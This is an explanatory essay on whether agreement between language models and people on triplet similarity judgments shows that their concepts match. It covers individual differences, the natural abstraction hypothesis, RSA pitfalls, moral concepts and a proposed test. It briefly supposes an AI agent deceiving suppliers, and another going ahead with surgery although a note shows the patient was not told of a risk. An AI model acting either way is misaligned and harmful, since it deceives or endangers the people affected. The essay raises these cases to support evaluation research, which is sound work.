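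A model can answer correctly about size and still produce a map unlike the human one if people don't judge by size alone. Perfect answers about diameter would put the objects in a line from small to large, while people asked to judge by size may still keep fruit somewhat apart from balls. The neutral results fit this explanation, since maps based mainly on kind would have little in common with human maps based purely on size. But the neutral answers could also contain some information about size. With only 46 objects, small differences between the correlations are also weak evidence.

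### Differences between people

Two people can also weight the same dimensions differently in the same situation. In *Alignment of Visual Brain Encoding Models with Individual Perceptual Similarity Judgments*, Chong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied eight people who had each spent up to 45 minutes arranging the same 100 photographs by similarity. The researchers started with DreamSim, an image model that others had trained on many people's judgments. DreamSim represents each picture with 1,792 numbers. For each of the eight people, they learned 1,792 weights, multiplied each picture's numbers by them, and calculated cosine similarity as usual.

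Each person's weights were fitted on 80 photographs and tested on pairs of the remaining 20. The average correlation with a person's own judgments rose from 0.245 with the shared model to 0.314 with personal weights, and it rose for all eight people. Some of this gain could come from adapting DreamSim to the arrangement task or to these photographs, which would help everyone equally. But people who made similar judgments also had similar personal models (a correlation of 0.77 across pairs of people), so the weights captured some individual differences.

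In a much larger study, *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, Higashi (2026) analysed ten datasets from about 20,000 raters, including odd-one-out data. Most of the judgments were of faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. Higashi compared a single model for everyone with models that allowed increasingly complex differences between people. The simplest of these gives each person their own positive weights on shared dimensions, much as Nosofsky's formula gives each situation its own weights.

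In one set of face triplets with 504 raters, using 20 answers from a new person raised the accuracy of predicting that person's other answers from 58.8 to 65.0 percent. In another set, where raters agreed closely, the gain was at most one percentage point. Modeling differences between raters in more complex ways than reweighting had almost no effect on accuracy in either set.

Ratings of how much people liked artworks required a more flexible model, because 28 percent of raters leaned against the majority on whether abstract or figurative works were better. Such reversals matter less for similarity judgments, since two people can disagree about whether abstract paintings are good and still agree about which paintings are alike.

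### What a pooled map averages over

SPoSE averages over the third objects in the triplets, but a map fitted to everyone's answers also averages over people and the respects they use. Suppose half the respondents put a weight of 0.8 on kind and the other half a weight of 0.2. When asked whether a chick is more similar to a parrot or a tractor, everyone in the first half firmly chooses the parrot and everyone in the second half firmly chooses the tractor. The pooled answers split 50 to 50, as they would if every respondent were undecided, so the map would look the same in both cases. The usual link functions treat an even split as a sign of equal distances, so this split pulls the parrot and the tractor towards the same distance from the chick, which is wrong for both groups.

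To separate these cases, researchers need either many answers from the same person or instructions that specify the respect in which to compare items. THINGS workers received no such instructions, but they gave about 380 answers each on average, compared with the 20 that Higashi used for faces. Researchers could therefore try to fit personal weights to the existing data, although everyday objects would probably require more answers per person because they differ in many more ways than faces do.

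## Whether agreement on triplets shows that concepts match

The table lists the main triplet experiments, which differ in who made the choices, what they compared and how researchers scored the agreement. Its fifth column gives the highest attainable score where one is known, and otherwise a point of comparison.

| Experiment | Whose choices | Items | Result | Ceiling or comparison | What agreement could show |
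|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haghiri and colleagues | Three people | 100 distorted photographs | 85% of answers predicted | At least 93% | A few dimensions describe how one person sees the distortions |
| THINGS | 12,340 people | 1,854 photographs | 64% of choices predicted | 67–69% | One map describes the average of many people |
| Muttenthaler and colleagues | Computed from image models | The same photographs | 54% for ViT-G/14, 61% with a probe | 67% | A network's distances group objects as people do |
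| AligNet | Computed from retrained image models | The same photographs | Mostly 60–62.5% | 67% | Training on human choices worked |
| Suresh and colleagues | Stated by GPT-3 | 30 names of tools and reptiles | 80% of variance in the human structure | 100% in theory | Answers separate tools from animals |
| Studdiford and colleagues | Stated by 77 language models | 128 object names | R² of up to 0.49 among open models | 1 in theory | Answers form a map like the human average |
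| Linhardt and colleagues | Computed and stated | 2,539 word triplets | 82% for Llama 3.1 8B | 82% for one person | A model predicts the majority's choice |
| Schiekiera and colleagues | Stated by eight language models | 5,000 nouns | Correlation of 0.43 with hidden states | 0.74 for other models' hidden states | Answers reflect the model's own geometry |

Across the experiments, models and people share broad groupings, such as animals, tools and food, but match less well within a group. Random triplets mostly test the broad groupings.

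Only the scores in the three rows about THINGS photographs can be compared with each other. ViT-G/14 with a probe is 82 percent of the way from guessing to the ceiling, and the map fitted to people's own choices is about 91 percent of the way. Llama 3.1 8B's score of 82 percent looks much higher than the scores in those rows, but its task had only two options and the target was the majority's choice, which is easier to predict than one person's. No formula converts an R² of 0.49 into either kind of score. The correlation of 0.43 compares a model with itself and involves no human data.

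### The hope that minds converge

Many people hope that such agreement reflects something deeper than similar test scores. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, calls his version the natural abstraction hypothesis. It has three parts:

- Most details of a physical system have no effect far away, so a short summary is enough to predict how it affects the rest of the world. For a gas, the summary is its temperature, pressure and volume rather than the position of every molecule.
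- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday life.
- A wide variety of minds, including artificial ones, learn roughly the same summaries.

Critics reply that even people divide up the world differently, depending on their culture and work. Wentworth accepts that a mind's needs and experience affect which concepts it uses, but he expects the available concepts to be roughly discrete. On his view, a mind may lack the concept of a tree, but two minds that have it will not have slightly different versions. He has been more confident about this for things people care about, such as trees and other people, than for human values themselves.

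Ramidi and Scharp defend a more modest claim, the Representational Alignment Hypothesis, which is that embeddings from different languages and from different kinds of data, such as text, images and brain recordings, have a common structure. They separate this from four stronger claims: that the common structure is growing, that it is accurate, that it is becoming more accurate, and that it captures the fundamental structure of reality. They reject the last and take no position on the other three. One of their arguments is that "dragon" is close to "serpent" and "monster" in both English and Portuguese embeddings, although dragons don't exist.

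One group of researchers matched image categories to words without paired examples, using only the similarities within each set, and classified 51.1 percent of images correctly, compared with 10 percent expected from guessing. Other results are weak, such as correlations of 0.06 and 0.09 between word embeddings and the electrical brain activity of people listening to stories.

Ramidi and Scharp attribute the common structure to people experiencing certain things together, such as mountains and trails, and then producing texts and pictures in which those things appear together. If they are right, agreement between people and today's models is only weak evidence for Wentworth's third claim. The models learned from material that people made, so they could have picked up human concepts that a mind taught with different material would never form.

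A copied concept may be as good in practice as a natural one. Suppose a company tells an AI agent to negotiate with suppliers but never to deceive them. Nobody can list every case of deception in advance, so the instruction works only if the agent's concept of deception covers the cases the company would object to. If a few thousand similarity questions could confirm this, developers could check an agent's concepts before relying on them. But matching triplet judgments might not show that concepts match, for several reasons.

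### A map has no boundaries

An embedding gives the positions of items but does not show where a concept begins or ends. Suppose a person and a model both place four acts on a line from honest to dishonest:

- planning a surprise party in secret, at 0;
- praising a disappointing gift, at 2;
- selling a car without mentioning a fault, at 5;
- forging an invoice, at 9.

The person and the model agree on all twelve anchored triplets. But if the person counts everything above 3 as deception and the model counts only what is above 7, they disagree about the car. More triplets about these acts would not reveal the disagreement. Adding the word "deception" as an item wouldn't reveal it either, since the answers would show which acts are closest to deception but not how close an act must be to count.

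The problem grows with the size of the map. There are more than 10²⁷ ways to divide 200 points in 20 dimensions into two groups with a flat boundary. Nearly all of these divisions would make absurd concepts, but two sensible boundaries can still differ on the few cases that matter most.

If a model and people see the same similarities between cases, it is easier to teach the model where a concept's boundary lies. If the model learns that selling a car while hiding its faults is deception, it can infer that forging an invoice is too. The safest way to find out where the model draws the boundary is still to ask it about individual cases.

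### The same geometry with different uses

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, examined how closely a network's geometry is tied to what the network does. They studied linear networks with two layers, which are simple enough to analyse exactly. The first layer multiplies an input *x* by a table of weights *W*₁ to produce the hidden representation, and the second multiplies the result by *W*₂ to produce the output:

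*y* = *W*₂*W*₁*x*.

For any invertible matrix *Q*, replacing *W*₁ with *QW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*Q*⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, because *Q*⁻¹ undoes *Q*. But this replacement can completely change the distances among the hidden representations.

A hypothetical network decides how strongly to object to a message. Its hidden representation has one number for harm and one for money.

| Message | Harm | Money |
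|---|---|---|
| Insult | 2 | 0 |
| Scam | 2 | 3 |
| Compliment | 0 | 0 |

If the second layer adds the two numbers, the objections are 2 to the insult, 5 to the scam and 0 to the compliment. With the insult as anchor, the squared distance is 9 to the scam and 4 to the compliment, so the network's computed choice is the compliment. If the harm column is multiplied by 3 and the second layer divides it by 3 again, the objections don't change. But the squared distance to the compliment rises to 36 while the squared distance to the scam stays at 9, so the choice switches to the scam.

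Conversely, two networks can both have exactly the numbers in the table and agree on every triplet, even if one blocks only what involves harm and the other only what involves money, so that the second would not block the insult.

Networks that recognise images can also change how they represent those images without changing how they classify them. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered it so that its representations of 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The altered network still assigned every training image to the same digit as before.

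These constructions show what is possible, not what usually happens. Braun and colleagues also proved that the freedom largely disappears in linear networks that best withstand small random changes to their weights. Such changes raise the expected error by an amount that depends on

‖*W*₁*X*‖² + ‖*W*₂‖²,

where *X* contains all the inputs and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries. All the networks that minimise this sum while solving the task perfectly have the same similarity matrix. Good performance on new data does not have this effect, and neither does robustness to noisy inputs.

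Ordinary training may favour small weights, so the geometry of real networks is probably more informative than the elephants suggest. Even so, networks that minimised the size of their weights had a different similarity matrix from networks that minimised the sum above, although both performed the same task. Nobody has proved a comparable result for large language models.

### Features that vary together

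Two systems can also produce similar distances from different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023) built an extreme case in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*. They trained one copy of VGG-16 on ordinary photographs from ten categories and another on the same photographs with a single added pixel, whose position indicated the category. The second copy classified images perfectly with the pixel and performed near chance without it, so it had learned almost nothing besides the pixel's position.

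The researchers had placed the pixels close together for categories that the first network represented as similar. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two normally trained ones. The score was much lower when the pixel positions were unrelated or inversely related to the first network's distances. It was also low on images without the pixel.

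They then repeated the experiment with recordings from the visual cortex of macaques. A network that relied entirely on a small patch in each image matched the monkeys' similarity matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs did.

Natural images contain no such pixels, and the researchers chose the positions to produce the effect. Dujmović and colleagues answer this fair objection by arguing that natural categories are nested, so many features vary together without anyone arranging it. Dogs are more like cats than airplanes in shape, colour and texture. A system that uses only texture could therefore produce much the same matrix as one that uses only shape. This seems plausible for THINGS, where VGG-16 and people often made the same choice for different reasons.

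Other work supports the general concern. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compared many pairs of small networks and found that RSA can mislead when some features dominate a representation. Grujičić (2024), in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, argues that RSA leaves open whether a network recognises objects by the same mechanism as the brain. According to *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, standard measures cannot distinguish networks that share circuits from networks that match only in their overall outputs.

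RSA can still be useful despite this evidence. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) proposes a measure that considers only the activity relevant to a classification task. In simulations, task-irrelevant features distorted RSA but not the new measure. In data from monkeys, though, the two measures were positively correlated, so the distortion may often be moderate.

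In a random list of acts, most lies are probably also unkind, so a model that grouped acts only by kindness would seem to understand honesty. Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing triplets whose items have conflicting features, such as a kind lie, a cruel lie and a kind truth. If the kind lie is the anchor, a model that compares honesty should choose the cruel lie as more similar, while one that compares kindness should choose the kind truth.

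### Rare cases and other tasks

Random triplets seldom compare the cases that matter most with one another. Suppose 10 of 200 items are borderline cases of deception. About 1 in 11,000 random triplets consists entirely of these items, or roughly 3 in a set of 30,600. A model could get all three wrong and its agreement would fall by only 0.01 percentage points.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, describe the same weakness in other comparisons between people and models. Psychologists usually design an experiment around a few conditions in which competing theories make different predictions. A model can fit the data well overall and still fail in those conditions. Shah and colleagues recommend checking those conditions separately and comparing several models, since a good fit by one model shows only that such a fit is possible.

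A model may also answer similarity questions as people would but not use the same distinctions in other tasks. Shah and colleagues point out that replies to a prompt may reflect learned habits of following instructions rather than the process a researcher wants to study. Answers can also differ greatly between two kinds of question, as when GPT-4 advised against stereotypes but matched words in stereotyped ways. If developers train a model on triplets, its answers to them are even weaker evidence of how it behaves on other tasks.

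### Similarity among moral concepts

Nearly all the triplet data concern concrete nouns. The exceptions, the emotion words and videos, do not include the concepts that people would most want an AI system to share, such as harm, consent and honesty. A photograph can't show whether a patient consented to an operation, because consent depends on what the patient knew and whether anyone applied pressure. Two cases can be identical except for one such fact, and models that separate hammers from lizards could easily miss it.

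*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) studied moral concepts with pairwise similarity ratings instead of triplets. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of acts, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office". They asked people to rate how similar pairs of acts were, and to rate each act from 0 to 100 for morality and for other values, including honesty and fairness. They then built a similarity matrix for each of several language models, using the model's embeddings or, for four GPT models, the model's ratings of how related two acts were.

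The researchers tested whether a more human-like matrix helps a simple learning program, the agent, learn what people value. In the first phase, the agent chose from only 25 of the acts. After each choice, it received a reward close to the human rating and used the matrix to predict the ratings of similar acts. After 1,000 choices, it chose among the other 25 acts without feedback.

A small case shows why the matrix matters. Suppose the agent knows that two acts have ratings of −3 and −2 on a scale from −3 to 3. Both are equally similar to a new act. If *c* is the similarity of each to the new act and *k* is their similarity to each other, the predicted rating of the new act is

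*c*(−3 − 2) / (1 + *k*).

With *k* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.6, the prediction is −2, so the agent should avoid the act. If *c* is only 0.15 in the agent's matrix, the prediction is −0.5 and the act looks almost harmless. Wynn and colleagues showed that errors of this kind, between familiar and new acts, do more damage than equally large errors among familiar acts.

In the simulations, agents whose matrices correlated more strongly with the human one earned higher rewards and chose fewer acts that people rated below 50. This held in both phases for every value except the difficulty of an act, for which a more human-like matrix gave no significant advantage on new acts. As a control, the researchers rewarded agents for the length of the descriptions, and the human matrix was not the best one for that task. The benefit is therefore specific to values related to how people compare acts.

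This is useful evidence that a human-like geometry makes human values easier to learn. It doesn't show that a language model with such a geometry will act on those values, because the researchers built the agents to predict rewards from the matrix, and a language model may not use its geometry that way. The agents also received an average of 40 rewards for each familiar act, far more feedback than most people would want to give. Wynn and colleagues call human-like representations "helpful (although not sufficient)" and warn against using their data to decide whether a model is safe. All their raters were English speakers in the United States.

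### How far people agree

Researchers need to know whether people share a concept with each other before asking whether a model shares it. The *Aligned Machine* benchmark didn't collect enough answers to show this. Its 115 participants saw two pairs of ordinary words or pictures and chose the pair whose members were more similar. The best text model matched their choices between pairs of words 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Models that also handle images matched 52 to 56 percent of choices on comparisons that mixed words and pictures.

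Exactly two people answered each of 161 comparisons, and they agreed on only 52.8 percent of them. The paper attributes its low agreement statistics to people choosing the two options about equally often, but that doesn't explain much, because the raw agreement was itself barely above chance.

The figure also sets a rough limit on the models' scores. If each person picks the more popular option with probability *p*, two people agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Agreement of 52.8 percent gives a *p* of about 0.62, so no model could match more than about 62 percent of individual answers to such comparisons. If some comparisons are harder than others, the limit is lower. With only 161 comparisons, the true limit could easily be several points higher or lower. Even so, a score of 56 percent may be much better than it looks.

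These 161 comparisons almost certainly mixed words and pictures, because comparisons between words had about nine answers each. People may agree more about words, but the paper gives no noise ceiling for word comparisons, so it is unclear how much of the best text model's 31 percent disagreement comes from the model and how much from the participants.

People could disagree even more about fairness or consent. A low score on such concepts would be hard to interpret without repeated answers to the same questions.

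### A test with 200 concepts

A test of moral concepts could begin with 200 of them, such as harm, consent, honesty, coercion and privacy, each with a one-sentence definition to avoid confusion between meanings. For a map in 20 dimensions, the sample-size rule gives

20 × 200 × log₂(200) ≈ 30,600

anchored answers, or 0.8 percent of the 3.9 million possible triplets. At the price that McKnight and Fyshe paid for GPT-3.5's answers, a model's share would cost about $15. Human answers would cost more. At ten seconds each, 30,600 answers would take 85 hours of work, and noisy answers might require two or three times as many. The test could proceed as follows.

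1. Collect the human answers, with an instruction that specifies what to compare, since context can change the result. Ask 25 people each of 1,000 extra triplets to estimate the noise ceiling, and recruit people from several countries so that their maps can be compared.
2. Ask each model the same questions, with the two options in both orders. For open models, also compute choices from the hidden states.
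3. Add triplets in which features conflict, such as the kind lie, the cruel lie and the kind truth, and score them separately.
4. Write 40 cases for each of 20 central concepts, in pairs that differ by one fact. For example, a patient agrees to surgery after hearing all the risks, or after the surgeon leaves out a serious one. Ask people and models whether each case counts as consent. This locates the boundaries that triplets miss.
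5. Give the models practical tasks in which the same distinctions matter but the prompt does not mention them. An agent that books operations might find a signed form in one file and a note in another that nobody told the patient about a risk. Record whether it goes ahead, and compare this with its answer to the matching case.

The researchers should write down their predictions before the last step and keep all the questions private, so that developers can't train on them.

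The main analysis would test whether agreement on triplets predicts behaviour in the practical tasks. More capable models may do better at both, so the researchers would need to check whether triplet scores improve the predictions after controlling for general ability and the answers about individual cases. They would also need many models, because with 30, even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.36 to be statistically significant.

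If triplet scores did not improve the predictions, developers would do better to ask models about cases directly, even when a model's map closely matched the human one. Any improvement would most likely appear in situations that none of the written cases covered, where a model has to rely on similarity to cases it already knows.
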